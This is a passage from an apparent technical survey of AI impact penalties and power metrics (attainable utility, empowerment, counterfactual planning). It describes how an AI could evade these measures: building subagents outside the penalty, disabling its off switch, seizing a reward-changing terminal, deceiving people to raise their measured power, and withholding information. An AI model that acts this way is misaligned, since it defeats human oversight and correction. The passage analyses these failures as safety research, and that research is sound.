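One example is an Uber driver without a passenger, who should wait where many likely passengers are nearby. The distribution over goals comes from where people order rides. A driver who gave every street equal weight might wait somewhere with few passengers, such as an industrial estate on a Sunday.

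The theorem assumes that the AI cannot affect when the person reveals the goal. Turner and colleagues warn that, to pursue its present objective, an AI that shares an environment with people may prevent them from correcting it. It may also move so far away that they can't easily reach it.

### Rewarding the AI for future tasks

Krakovna and colleagues also begin with a task the AI will learn about later, and they turn it into a reward the AI can calculate as it works. Each future task is to reach one particular state. Let F(i) be the probability of task i and Vᵢ∗(s) its value from state s, which is the average of γᵈ from the earlier examples. The extra reward is:

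Extra reward in s = β × D(s) × (F(1) × V₁∗(s) + F(2) × V₂∗(s) + …)

γ is the probability that the present task continues, so D(s) is 1 when the task ends and 1 − γ before that. The weight β sets how much future tasks matter, and the researchers use the highest value that still lets the AI finish its present task. In their experiments, every state is equally likely to be the goal. If the starting state were the only possible goal, the formula would reduce to a reward for being able to undo everything.

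This reward gives the AI a reason to interfere with events unrelated to its task. The paper's smallest example has two states, which could be a dish of sushi on a belt and the same dish eaten. Let F(0) and F(1) be the probabilities that a future task needs the dish uneaten or eaten. The tasks are worth F(1) on average once the dish has been eaten, and F(0) + γ × F(1) while it is still there, since the AI can let the customer eat it one step later. The AI therefore gains by holding the dish back whenever F(0) is greater than (1 − γ) × F(1). With γ = 0.9 and equal probabilities, holding it back is worth 0.95 per step and letting it go is worth 0.5. With this γ, the customer gets the dish only if tasks that need it eaten are at least ten times as likely as tasks that need it uneaten.

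Krakovna and colleagues add a reference agent, so the designer doesn't have to find the right probabilities for the sushi and every other process in the restaurant. The reference agent starts from the inaction baseline or from the result of some other default policy. Both hypothetical agents pursue the same future task, and the AI is rewarded for that task only when both have reached the goal. If they need n and n′ steps, the task is worth γ raised to the larger of the two numbers. The AI can lower this value by making the goal harder to reach, but it can't raise it above the default. Since the customer eats the sushi by default, tasks that need it uneaten are worth nothing whatever the AI does.

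Krakovna and colleagues prove that, in a world without chance, the default policy now earns at least as much extra reward as any other. They point out that this changes when events are random. Suppose a visitor has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. If random events occur independently in the AI's world and the reference world, the vase survives in both with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Blocking the visitor raises this to 0.9, so the AI again has a reason to interfere. If the same random events occurred in both worlds, the probability would be 0.9 whether or not the AI blocked the visitor. A simulator can repeat the same random events, but it is unclear how to do this in a real room.

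The table gives the average number of interferences or side effects per episode. In the coin worlds, boxes block the way to two or three coins, and pushing a box into a place where it gets stuck counts as a side effect.

| Extra reward | Sushi: interference | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
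| Future tasks, no reference agent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, with reference agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Without the reference agent, the neural-network version interfered 0.64 times per episode in the sushi world. The reference agent prevents this interference but also removes any credit for improvements.

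### Testing random goals against other goals

The attainable utility penalty relies on the hope that protecting random goals also protects the goal people really have. In a 2022 paper, Turner and colleagues tested this more directly than the earlier experiments had. They returned to the Options world, where the AI should not push a crate into a corner, and the Damage world, where it should not bump into a pacing person. One agent had a penalty based on 20 random goals, and the other had no penalty. After ten steps, the researchers replaced the task with a goal neither agent had seen and calculated how much each could still achieve. If a goal gives a reward of at most 1 per step, its total value is at most 250.

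| Advantage of the agent with the penalty | Options | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Share of 1,000 random new goals on which it did better | 78% | 49% |
| Mean difference on those goals | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| Median difference on those goals | 10.27 | −0.03 |
| Difference on the goal the designers intended | 472 | 495 |
| Difference on the exact opposite of that goal | −2 | −20 |

The intended goal subtracts 2 points per step for the side effect, about 500 in total, which is why the numbers in the fourth row are large. The last row is reassuring because the penalty lowered the score very little even when the designers turned out to want the opposite of what they had intended.

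The Damage column is evidence against the idea that random goals can stand in for the intended one. Bumping into the person took about 500 points off the intended goal but made almost no difference to a typical random goal. Turner and colleagues are unsure why the two worlds differ. The reason may be that a random goal gives the hypothetical agent no reason to keep the person there.

In this world, contact removes the person, and a pacing person changes the state at every step. Suppose the person alternates between two spots, and the agent must stand in one of two places. With the person present, each place gives the average of two random rewards, and the better place yields about 0.617 per step. With the person gone, each place gives a single random reward, and the better one yields about 0.667. For many random goals, the best plan is therefore to bump into the person and then stand still,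 so an AI that has already done so loses nothing on those goals. The penalty can still keep the AI away from the person, because it adds up the sizes of gains and losses without letting them cancel.

The SafeLife experiments give only limited support for using random goals. The single auxiliary goal that worked came from a network trained to compress views of the game, so it reflected what varied in those views. Turner and colleagues also tried a goal that was a random weighting of the picture. It prevented 48% of the side effects in the task where new cells appeared at random, but made no difference when the agent had to remove red cells. Using more than two auxiliary goals also made the results worse, the opposite of what happened in the small worlds. Turner and colleagues suspect that the values of different goals are strongly correlated, but do not prove it.

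### When the values of different goals move together

They do prove a result about changes that the AI can undo. If the AI can get between two states in k steps in either direction, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, then no goal's value differs between the two states by more than (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.996 and k = 10, this is about 9.8 out of a possible 250. Such a change can't do much harm to any goal of this kind, even one that isn't on the designer's list.

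Irreversible changes can still affect most goals in the same direction, as shutdown does. Turner and colleagues also give everyday examples in which time spent on one goal is lost to others, such as a hike that delays the trip to the airport.

The values differ when an irreversible change exchanges one set of possibilities for another. Suppose a robot melts a wedding ring into a small gold cube. The cube can lie in as many places as the ring could, so the average value of a random goal need not change. A measure that counts losses separately, as relative reachability does, would penalize the change because states with the ring in them can no longer be reached, but it would penalize melting the cube into a ring just as much.

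A uniform distribution over states doesn't reflect how much things matter. If a paper clip is either straight or permanently bent, bending it removes half of all states. If a person is either alive or dead, the person's death also removes half. The weight each object gets depends on how finely the designer describes it. Jamming a dial with 100 positions removes 99% of the states, so it counts as worse than either.

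Single-state goals are also far more specific than the goals people have. Someone who wants an open cabinet doesn't usually care which way the pencils on the desk are pointing, but a single goal state specifies both. Krakovna and colleagues expect their all-or-nothing goals to cover many richer ones, because an AI that spares two vases also keeps any task that needs both possible. This reasoning works less well for goals that a person can partly achieve, or for goals about how something happens. For example, the final state may look the same whether a guest left willingly or a robot pushed the guest out.

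### Choosing the list

A designer who knows what an AI will be asked to do can use those tasks as the hypothetical agent's possible goals. *Anticipatory Planning* (2023) describes a robot that moves coloured blocks and estimates the expected effort of later tasks drawn from a known set. A planner that considered only the present task put a white block in the blue region, where it was in the way when the next task required another block there. The anticipatory planner moved the white block straight to the white region, which took slightly more effort but saved moving it again.

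A list like this, or one learned from human feedback, protects only what somebody thought to include, which is also the problem for the diner who never imagined wanting salad. Random goals were attractive mainly because nobody had to think of what to include.

The cabinet example shows how much depends on the list. Losing the note lowers the value of opening the cabinet from 0.9 to 0.009. Suppose that all the goals on the list are equally likely and that the others don't depend on the note:

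| Goals the designer counts | Cost of losing the note |
|---|---|
| Opening the cabinet only | 0.891 |
| Opening the cabinet and one other | 0.446 |
| Opening the cabinet and nine others | 0.089 |
| Ten goals that don't need the cabinet | 0 |

In the original example, where clearing the desk earns a reward of 0.1, the AI keeps the note if the weight β is above about 0.112. If only one goal in ten needs the cabinet, β has to be above 1.12, and if only one in a hundred does, above 11.2. Raising β also makes the AI more reluctant to do anything that affects the other goals. If no goal on the list needs the cabinet, the AI throws the note away at any β.

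The loss of 0.089 is an average over ten possible owners of the desk. Nine of them would lose nothing, but the tenth, who keeps medicine in the cabinet, would lose 0.891.

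## Choosing what the hypothetical agent knows and how well it decides

In the cabinet example, if the designer assumes that the person doesn't know the code, the person loses 0.891 when the AI throws away the note. If the designer assumes that the person does know the code, the loss is zero, so the AI can throw the note away without penalty.

The same happens with anything whose only use is to inform people. If an AI removed the label from every bottle in a pharmacy, a hypothetical pharmacist who knows everything would still pick the right bottle each time. Assuming full information may improve an idealised adviser's recommendations, but assuming it when measuring what real people could achieve hides the loss of everything they rely on to find things out.

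### Whose knowledge a Q-value contains

A designer can make this assumption without noticing, because it is part of the standard definition of a Q-value. The state includes the cabinet's code, so cabinets with codes 417 and 418 are in different states, and the optimal policy enters the correct code in each.

The AI in Turner and colleagues' experiments learns its auxiliary Q-values from its own experience. If the cabinet had the same code in every training episode, such an AI would eventually find the code by trial and error. It would then assign the goal a value of about 0.9 with or without the note. This value would be a fair estimate of what the AI could do but a poor estimate of what the desk's owner could do.

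It doesn't help if the AI is unsure of the code too, as long as it works out the best plan for each possible code and then averages. The order of the two steps matters, as it did for the diner choosing a menu:

Best plan for each code, then the average over codes: 0.9

Average over codes for each plan, then the best plan: 0.009

In the first calculation, each of 1,000 hypothetical people knows the code to their own cabinet. The second calculation suits someone who still won't know the code when they reach the keypad.

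Empowerment has the same weakness if the AI computes it from the true state. One code opens the cabinet and the other 999 leave it shut, so a single try has two distinguishable results, and the person's empowerment is 1 bit whether or not they have the note. If the calculation treats the code as unknown, a single try without the note gives only about 0.0005 bits.

In the main version of the human power metric, people's behaviour depends on the state, so the designer has to build people's ignorance into the model of how they behave. In a supplement to their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham also give a version in which a person acts on a memory, a list of everything they have observed so far. Someone who has never seen the note then has to guess. This version also makes the AI averse to leaving people uncertain. For example, a person might have 0.86 bits of power if they have read the note and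 almost none if they haven't, with a probability of 1/2 for each. Averaging the sums inside the logarithm would give about 0.49 bits. Heitzig and Potham average the inverses of those sums instead, which gives about 0.37 bits, so the AI gains more by making sure that the person has read the note. The drawback is that the number of possible memories grows quickly, reaching about a million after 20 steps with two possible observations per step.

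### Fixed plans and plans that react

People also learn while they act. In another made-up example, a person has two keys, only one of which opens a door, and time for one try. As soon as they begin, a lamp lights up to show which key is right.

Empowerment in its original form considers only plans fixed in advance. Such a plan can't make use of the lamp, so each key opens the door with probability 1/2. The person can also leave the door alone, and then it certainly stays shut. If they try a key with probability q, the door ends up open with probability q/2, and the mutual information between plan and result is:

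I = H(q/2) − q

H(q/2) is the uncertainty, in bits, about an event with probability q/2. The formula subtracts q because each try leaves one bit of uncertainty about whether the door will open. I is largest at q = 0.4, where it equals 0.722 − 0.4 ≈ 0.32 bits, which is log₂(5/4).

If the plan can react to the lamp, the person can open the door for certain by using whichever key the lamp shows, or keep it shut for certain by leaving it alone, so the person has 1 bit.

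If the AI covers the lamp, the measure based on fixed plans stays at 0.32 bits, so it gives the AI no reason to leave the lamp uncovered. The measure based on reacting falls from 1 bit to 0.32 bits. The human power metric also allows for reacting. With ζ = 2 and no discounting, it happens to give the same values, log₂(1 + 1) = 1 with the lamp uncovered and log₂(1 + 0.5²) ≈ 0.32 with it covered.

Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, show that fixed plans can badly mislead an agent. They built a grid world in which a narrow corridor leads to an open square coloured like a chessboard. On one colour only left and right are safe moves, and on the other only up and down. A wrong move sends the agent to a corner of the corridor, where it is stuck for a long time. Safe moves sometimes fail and leave the agent where it was, so an agent that follows a fixed list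 of moves soon loses track of which colour it is on.

Gregor and his co-authors calculated the exact empowerment of each cell for fixed plans of one to six moves. The open square scored low, and its score fell as the plans got longer, because a longer plan is more likely to end in the trap. The highest scores were in the corridor near the trap, so an agent that maximised this measure would go there and stay. An agent that could observe its position learned to cross the square safely. The researchers compare following a fixed plan to walking through a city with every step decided in advance, which would almost certainly lead to being hit by a car.

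They also compared the two kinds of plan in grids where a random push follows every step. The table gives the approximate number of different places the agent could reliably reach:

| World | Steps | Fixed plans | Plans that react |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open grid, 6 by 6 | 6 | 2.7 | 5.8 |
| Open grid, 10 by 10 | 10 | 3.7 | 12.6 |
| Open grid, 10 by 10 | 20 | 4.1 | 15.1 |
| Four rooms, 25 by 25 | 25 | 4.7 | 45.9 |

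These figures are estimates from trained networks. One network chooses the actions, and a second is trained to infer them from the final view. The first is rewarded for varied choices that the second can still infer. For the fixed plans, the researchers hid everything between the first view and the last. Kwon (2020) later found in *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* that this algorithm's reward is biased in worlds with chance events, so training settles below the maximum. The exact ratios are therefore uncertain, though a tenfold gap in the largest world is hard to explain by bias alone.

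Gregor and colleagues add that only options an agent can learn to use should count. They would have an agent seek the states where it expects to have the most control after learning, even if it has more control elsewhere now. An AI that measures a person's options must likewise either count what the person could learn to do or count only what they can do today. If it counts only what they can do today, selling a beginner's piano barely lowers its measure of that person's options.

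### How many options to offer

The people in these examples make the best use of whatever they know, but real people sometimes press the wrong button or pick the wrong item from a long list. Economists call this bounded rationality, which means choosing imperfectly because of mistakes or limited attention.

Heitzig and Potham model it with a number β that measures how reliably a person chooses. (This is not the β that weighted the person's loss in the cabinet example.) At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows they make fewer mistakes. Suppose that an AI offers k options, each of which fulfils a different goal. The right option has a value of 1 for the person and the others have 0. The model makes the person e^β times as likely to pick the right option as any particular wrong one:

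Chance of picking the right option = e^β/(e^β + k − 1)

Each of the k goals has this chance as its capability, so the person's power is:

Power = log₂(k × (e^β/(e^β + k − 1))^ζ)

A longer menu adds goals but makes each of them harder to get. The two effects balance where the derivative of the logarithm is zero:

1/k = ζ/(e^β + k − 1), so k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

With ζ = 2, the best menu has about 6 options at β = 2 and about 19 at β = 3. The table shows the trade-off for β = 2:

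| Options | Chance of getting the right one | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 |
| 100 | 7% | −1.05 |

An AI that maximised channel capacity would offer as many options as it could. The power metric avoids that, but with its best menu the person still gets the wrong item 40% of the time. Someone ordering medicine would presumably prefer two options and an 88% chance of getting the right one. A designer can shorten the menu by raising ζ. At ζ = 3 the formula gives about three options, and the person gets the right one 79% of the time.

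Imperfect choice also changes the earlier comparison between a lamp with 1,024 colours and a pair of switches that unlock the door and call a nurse. With ζ = 2, the AI now prefers the switches if β is below about 4.2, because the person would rarely select the colour they wanted. The importance of reaching a nurse doesn't affect this preference, and the AI would still choose the lamp for someone who selects more accurately.

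The AI can do harm if it overestimates β. If it believes that β is 3 when it is really 2, it offers 19 options and expects the person to choose correctly about 53% of the time, but the person does so only 29% of the time. Heitzig and Potham warn that faults in training could produce convenient but inaccurate models of human behaviour, a kind of wishful thinking. They also suggest letting β depend on the situation. The AI would then have a reason to bring about situations in which people choose well, for instance by not asking for a decision in the middle of the night.

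### How often to ask for confirmation

An AI that expects mistakes has a reason to check an order before carrying it out. Suppose a person wants either A or B and gives the wrong order with probability ε each time. The AI acts only after k matching orders in a row, and if the orders don't match, the round starts again. Each order takes one step.

All k orders are right with probability p = (1 − ε)ᵏ, and all are wrong with probability εᵏ. With the remaining probability, q = 1 − p − εᵏ, there is another round. The person's capability for the goal they have in mind adds up success in the first round, the second, and so on:

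C = γᵏp × (1 + γᵏq + (γᵏq)² + …) = γᵏp/(1 − γᵏq)

With ε = 10% and γ = 0.99, this gives:

| Orders required | Capability | Chance that the AI finally does the wrong thing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.891 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.964 | 1.2% |
| 3 | 0.958 | 0.14% |
| 4 | 0.941 | 0.015% |

Two orders are best, the second confirming the first. A third would prevent a few more mistakes, but the harm from the extra delay would slightly outweigh that benefit. Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper gives three orders for the same numbers, because its version of the formula doesn't discount the round that succeeds. So the AI's behaviour can depend on a detail that nobody would notice in conversation.

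The formula calls for more checking as a person's error rate rises, but only up to a point. It gives one order at an error rate of 1%, two at 10%, and three at 30%. At 48% it gives two again, because a person who is almost guessing will often fail to confirm a correct order.

The calculation assumes that the AI values only the person's current power. If it also values their later power, it asks more often, because each further question delays the irreversible act that ends the person's choice. A more patient AI also asks more often. With γ = 0.9999, the best number of orders rises to four, and it keeps growing as γ approaches 1, so the AI could annoy the person with its questions.

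The formula also treats mistakes as independent of each other. That is true of slips of the finger, but someone who has confused two patients' names will give the same wrong order twice and confirm it confidently.

### Why the AI would bind itself

People plan better when they can predict what a machine will do, so an AI that measures their capabilities gains by being predictable. Heitzig and Potham illustrate this with a robot that can do task A or task B and a person who has two unlabelled buttons. The robot can commit itself to doing A when the person presses button 1 and B when they press button 2. It can keep its reactions to itself. Or it can simply do one of the tasks without waiting. With ζ = 2 and a person who makes no mistakes, the three choices compare as follows:

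| What the robot does | Capability for A | Capability for B | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits to what each button does | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Does A without waiting | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Plans a reaction but keeps it secret | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1 |

A person who doesn't know what each button does can only press one at random, so a sensible but undisclosed plan scores worst. The robot therefore labels its buttons. But if the person would press the right labelled button less than 71% of the time, the robot scores higher by doing A without asking. So a low estimate of someone's competence can give the AI a reason to stop consulting them.

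In this calculation, the person expects the robot to do the worst thing it hasn't ruled out. Heitzig and Potham chose this assumption because it makes commitments worthwhile, and they don't present it as realistic. Their choice shows that a designer may pick a false assumption about people for the behaviour it produces.

In the 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham need only a milder assumption, that the person thinks any action the AI hasn't ruled out is possible. They prove that an AI facing one perfectly rational person does best to commit at the start to what it would have done anyway. The AI behaves the same either way, so whatever the person's goal, their old plan works as well as before, and knowing the AI's policy may let them find a better one. The theorem relies on a correct model of the world. If the AI discovered something it hadn't foreseen, it would still have to keep its commitment.

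No person could take in a complete policy, so the AI has to choose what to announce. For a case with a few buttons, Heitzig and Potham suggest dividing the possible goals into one group per button and finding the best policy for each group. The AI then moves each goal to the group whose policy serves it best, and repeats both steps until little changes.

### When false beliefs raise the score

An AI that scores people's actual success, and models their beliefs in order to predict it, may also find that false beliefs work better than true ones. Heitzig and Potham's example from 2025 has two rational people who each choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. Each has a goal of their own, and the table gives their chances of attaining it:

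| Choices | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| First defects, second cooperates | 1 | 1/3 |
| First cooperates, second defects | 1/3 | 1 |
| Both defect | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Each person does better by defecting if they expect the other to cooperate (1 rather than 3/4), and by cooperating if they expect the other to defect (1/3 rather than 1/6). If both have correct beliefs, one defects and the other cooperates. But if the AI convinces each that the other will defect, both cooperate and each has a chance of 3/4.

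With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, the lie raises the score by about 1.5 bits. This advantage doesn't depend on the metric's aversion to inequality, because the two chances add up to 1.5 with the lie and 1.33 without it. An enforceable agreement to cooperate would achieve the same score without lying, but the AI has no way to arrange one in the example.

Heitzig and Potham are undecided about whether such manipulation is always bad, since it happens only when it increases people's measured power. They suggest that a designer could subtract a penalty for the difference between what people believe about each other and what the AI predicts. This would discourage deception, but the AI could still lie if the gain were large enough.

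An AI may also have reasons to hide information from a person even when they share exactly the same goal. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) studies an assistant and a person who pursue the same reward, although only the person knows what it is. The assistant can convey something it knows by interfering with what the person observes. For example, it could suppress an advertisement for a shop that it knows has closed. The paper's experiment confirms that interfering has a drawback, because it also destroys useful information.

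The assistant may have further reasons to interfere, depending on how the person decides. If they take whatever looks best at the moment, the assistant may hide something to learn what they want. A diner who always picks the cheaper restaurant reveals nothing about their taste in food, but might reveal it if the assistant hid the prices. The paper proves that this reason disappears if the person acts optimally or can tell the assistant what they prefer. Irrational decisions create another incentive to interfere. A designer who assumes an ideal decision-maker would therefore fail to predict some of the interference that ordinary people would face.

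### Planning in a deliberately altered world

In the cases above, the designer tries to describe people accurately or runs into problems by not doing so. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, instead proposes deliberately giving a hypothetical agent a false picture of the world. The AI learns a model of the real world, and its program then changes that model in a way the designer has chosen. The AI works out what an optimal agent would do in the altered world and takes the same action in the real one.

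One use is designing an off switch. In the altered model, pressing the switch does nothing, so the hypothetical agent has no direct reason to guard it. The real AI copies that agent's actions and stops when someone presses the real switch.

Another use is a terminal through which people can replace the AI's reward function. Suppose that the present function counts new paperclips. The AI can make 10 paperclips, or it can use the terminal to give itself a function that pays 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ at every step:

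| Action | Reward now | Next reward, accurate model | Next reward, altered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make paperclips | 10 | at most 10 | same for both actions |
| Enter the new function | 0 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | same for both actions |

With an accurate model, the AI takes over the terminal, and would fight people for it even with a 1% chance of winning. In the altered model, the current function scores all later steps, no matter what anyone types into the terminal, so tampering gains the AI nothing and loses it 10 paperclips. When people actually enter a new function, the AI builds its next altered model around that one, so people can still correct the AI.

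Holtman argues that an AI clever enough to notice that its model has been altered would still not protect its switch. Only the agent in the altered model is trying to maximise the reward, and the real AI is a program that computes what that agent would do. This argument holds for a program that really computes its actions this way, but it is weaker for a neural network that has only been trained towards the same behaviour.

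Holtman also describes how the method can fail. The hypothetical agent might plan to threaten people unless they make paperclips, and the threat works better if the agent first blocks access to the switch. The agent might also turn the terminal into paperclips, since it contains metal. To prevent this, Holtman suggests putting the terminal far from the factory and keeping scrap metal closer. In simulations from his earlier work, people in the altered world attacked the agent because their terminal didn't work. The AI's predictions of this attack affected what it did in the real world, where the terminal did work.

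As a further safeguard, the AI stops if the hypothetical agent's expected total reward rises above a fixed limit. Holtman treats this total as a measure of the AI's power, whether from intelligence or resources. The total is the attainable utility for the AI's own task, and because it is used as a cut-off, no reward can outweigh it.

A designer could apply the same method to the two people who cooperate because of a lie. If the AI can't change what people believe about each other in the altered model, it gains nothing by lying to them. But it also gains nothing by telling them the truth, so it would have no reason to correct a dangerous misunderstanding. The example of the person who knows the cabinet's code whatever happens to the note also uses an altered model, though the designer may not have intended this. Because the AI can't change what that person knows, it has no reason to keep the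 note.

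## Choosing which means count as the agent's own

A designer also has to decide which means the hypothetical agent can use. Attainable utility is computed for one agent with one set of actions. If something else becomes able to reach a goal, the agent's attainable utility changes only if the agent could make use of that thing. *Low impact agency* calls such measures indexical because, like the word "I", they depend on who is at the centre. A penalty on the AI's own power therefore leaves out anything the AI sets going and no longer controls. When measuring people's power, a designer has to decide whether the AI's help counts as part of their means.

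### A machine outside the penalty

Stuart Armstrong showed the problem in a small grid world with two buttons. The AI's task gives a reward of 1 when any robot first reaches the blue button, and the only auxiliary goal does the same for the red button. The AI starts eight steps from the red button, so with γ = 0.9 the auxiliary goal's initial value is 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.430. The penalty applies whenever this value rises above what it would be if the AI had never acted. Nothing else moves, so that baseline stays at 0.430.

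The short route to the blue button takes nine steps, but the AI would incur a penalty on it because it passes close to the red button. The AI's penalty-free route takes 28 steps through a corridor. The task is worth 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.387 by the short route and 0.9²⁸ ≈ 0.052 by the long one.

Suppose the AI can build a subagent, a machine that acts without further orders. The AI stays where it is and the machine takes the short way. At one point the machine is a single step from the red button, so a value computed for the machine would be 0.9. But the formula measures what the AI itself could achieve, and the AI is still eight steps away, so its value stays at 0.430 and it incurs no penalty. Building the machine is worthwhile if it takes fewer than 19 steps.

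This works only if the AI can't control the machine. If it could send the machine to the red button, doing so would be its best plan for the auxiliary goal, and the plan's value would rise as the machine came closer to the button. So the penalty gives the AI a reason to build machines it doesn't control, when a designer would want the opposite.

The designer could try adding the machine's abilities to the AI's, but this requires a rule for recognising subagents. Armstrong asks how the rule would treat a boulder that the AI has set rolling past the red button. It makes no sense to ask what the boulder could achieve if it wanted to, and a machine programmed only to go straight ahead has no more choice than the boulder. Counting everybody's abilities would remove the need for this rule, but then the AI would incur a penalty whenever a person became more capable.

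In another of Armstrong's examples, from the post *Appendix*, certain squares permanently give any robot that reaches them the power to teleport. The penalty makes the AI zigzag down a corridor so that it always stays two moves from the nearest such square. A separate machine can walk straight onto one, and the AI's penalty is still zero. A commenter suggested that this happens because the AI "treats itself specially". The formula varies the AI's goal but holds the machine's behaviour fixed. Turner accepted the example and wrote that an AI can make the formal measurement of its power stop reflecting its actual power. He called this the main open challenge left in impact measurement.

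### Which penalties still hold

The effect of a subagent depends on the baseline and on what the penalty counts. Armstrong's results also cover a non-indexical measure, which compares a very long list of facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange, with what they would have been without the AI.

| What the penalty counts | Stepwise inaction baseline | Inaction baseline |
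|---|---|---|
| Changes in facts about the world | neutralised | holds |
| Losses in what the AI could achieve | neutralised | holds |
| Gains in what the AI could achieve | neutralised | mostly neutralised |

With the stepwise baseline, doing nothing never incurs a penalty. Once the machine is running, the AI can do nothing from then on, and whatever the machine does adds nothing to the penalty. Only building the machine could incur one.

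With the inaction baseline, the comparison continues for as long as the AI exists, so a penalty on losses still restricts the AI. In one of Armstrong's variations, the AI is 15 steps from the red button and has the only set of legs. If it gives the legs to an independent machine, its value for the red button drops from 0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.206 to 0. The AI can avoid the penalty by keeping the machine under its orders, because a machine that would go to the red button on command still counts as the AI's means.

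A penalty on gains still has some effect with this baseline. If the machine were about to press the red button, the AI could achieve the auxiliary goal just by waiting, so its value for that goal would rise towards 1. The machine must therefore avoid pressing the button, although it may go right up to it. This is a weaker restriction than the original one, which was against becoming able to press the button.

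A penalty on losses thus favours machines that the AI controls, while a penalty on gains favours machines that it doesn't. Holtman expected the first effect in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020). With limited resources and an uncertain future, an AI that must keep many abilities should build only subagents that it can easily stop or redirect. In an example from Holtman's earlier *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), an AI runs a car factory and can add a second assembly line. For the same price, it can put the line under a subagent that obeys a stop signal or under one that ignores it. One version of the AI builds the line that it can stop, but sends the signal only after people have pressed their own button. The line makes ten more petrol cars in the meantime, a drawback that the AI ignored beforehand.

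The results in the table are less certain to hold in larger worlds. Armstrong proves that an AI can build a suitable subagent without penalty if it can do so in a single action. Real construction takes many steps, and any of them might change what the AI could achieve. Armstrong gives small examples in which no step does, and argues that a very capable AI would usually find such a sequence of steps. However, he calls this the part of the argument most open to criticism.

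*Low impact agency* points out that the subagent could also be a person whom the AI persuades to do the work. The paper also explains why a penalty on losses, such as relative reachability, is weaker than the table suggests. A subagent doesn't directly defeat the penalty, but it lets the AI gain power, and a powerful AI can change a great deal while keeping its own options. For example, an AI that can make a perfect copy of any vase loses very little by breaking one.

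These results make it harder to choose a baseline. The stepwise baseline did best in the experiments with vases and conveyor belts, but it fails in every row here. The inaction baseline works in two of the three rows, but it led an AI to put a rescued vase back on the belt.

### What "optimal from here" depends on

The AI can get the same result without a machine. In the world with two buttons, suppose it can make itself unable to turn while walking. It could then take the short way itself. Its value for the auxiliary goal would not rise as it passed the red button, because it could not turn towards the button. The lock in the earlier example, which kept an AI away from a red button it never meant to press, worked the same way.

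A subagent can impose the same kind of restriction from outside, by obstructing the AI if it ever pursues the auxiliary goal and leaving it alone otherwise. In both cases, "optimal from here" means the best the AI has left itself able to do.

Armstrong concludes that the problem is one clause of the penalty. The formula measures how well a goal would be achieved *if the AI pursued it*, so an AI that controls what would happen in that case also controls the result.

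### Measuring the AI's own task

Turner's reply, published in 2020, was to measure the AI's ability to do its own task. An AI usually wants power so that it can do its task better. It might hold down its measured ability to reach some red button while gaining power for its real purpose, but it can't become better at its task without becoming better at its task. If V is the AI's optimal value for the task, the new penalty is:

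Penalty = λ × max(V after the action − V after waiting, 0)/(V now − Q-value of waiting)

The numerator counts only gains and leaves out any reward the action earns immediately, so the AI may collect reward as long as it doesn't become more able to collect it later. The denominator is the value lost by wasting one step. Turner chose it because a very capable AI is already close to the maximum value. Suppose waiting leaves the task worth 0.98 and the best action raises it to 0.99, with a discount small enough to ignore. The original formula divides the gain of 0.01 by 0.98, which gives about 0.01. Dividing the gain by the 0.01 lost by waiting gives 1 instead.

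But this scale penalizes harmless progress as much as a takeover. Suppose the AI is three steps from its goal in an empty room and γ = 0.9. A step forward leaves the task worth 0.81 and waiting leaves it worth 0.729, a gain of 0.081. The value now is 0.729 and the Q-value of waiting is 0.656, a difference of 0.073. The penalty is therefore λ times 0.081/0.073, or about 1.11λ. The ratio is the same, 1/γ, for any best action that gives no immediate reward, whether the AI is crossing a room or seizing a factory.

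Turner tested the new penalty in the world where the AI can reach its goal only by disabling its off switch. The AI disabled the switch for any λ up to 1 under the original version without rollouts, but only for λ up to 0.125 under the new one. This is a clear improvement, but Turner notes that the penalty comes from taking the best route to the goal. An AI on an equally long route with no switch in the way would incur the same penalty, so the test does not show that the formula distinguishes between the two routes.

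Krakovna objected that the new penalty no longer prevents side effects, even in principle. In her example, an AI earns reward for designing new viruses in a laboratory. If a virus escapes and causes a pandemic, the AI need not have become any better at designing viruses, so it incurs no penalty, but it would incur one for reading a biology textbook. She also expected the AI either to do nothing or simply to maximise its reward, depending on λ, because the penalty and the task measure the same thing.

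Turner agreed that the approach was "wildly inappropriate" for problems like SafeLife, where the aim is to protect green cells, but he was thinking of much more capable systems. He argued that such an AI would know that breaking vases gets it into trouble and would avoid doing so as long as people had power over it, so the important thing was to stop it from taking that power. Krakovna doubted that this covers the worst cases, since a pandemic or an accidental nuclear war can happen without anybody taking over the world.

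Shah questioned whether the idea makes sense, asking what it would mean to work on curing cancer without becoming more able to cure cancer. Turner compared it to telling a factory manager to make many paperclips this month without increasing the factory's capacity. Shah replied that this sounds clear only because people already know roughly what capacity is. He could not say whether repairing a broken machine, making people work longer hours or finding better steel would count as increasing capacity. Turner called these good questions and left them for later.

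The new penalty doesn't solve the subagent problem either. Armstrong pointed out that at each step of building a subagent, the AI's prospects for its own task can be the same as if it had paused, so it incurs no penalty. After that, the AI does nothing and the penalty stays at zero. Turner basically agreed that an AI able to restrict its own future actions can undermine the measure. He wrote that the problem had survived all his other changes, which was some, but not strong, evidence that it is harder than the rest.

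These penalties remain useful for an AI with few means. The agents in SafeLife could create and destroy cells but could not build a subagent, and the penalty reduced the damage they caused. An AI that writes software, by contrast, can start another program with a single command.

### When the AI's help counts as the person's own means

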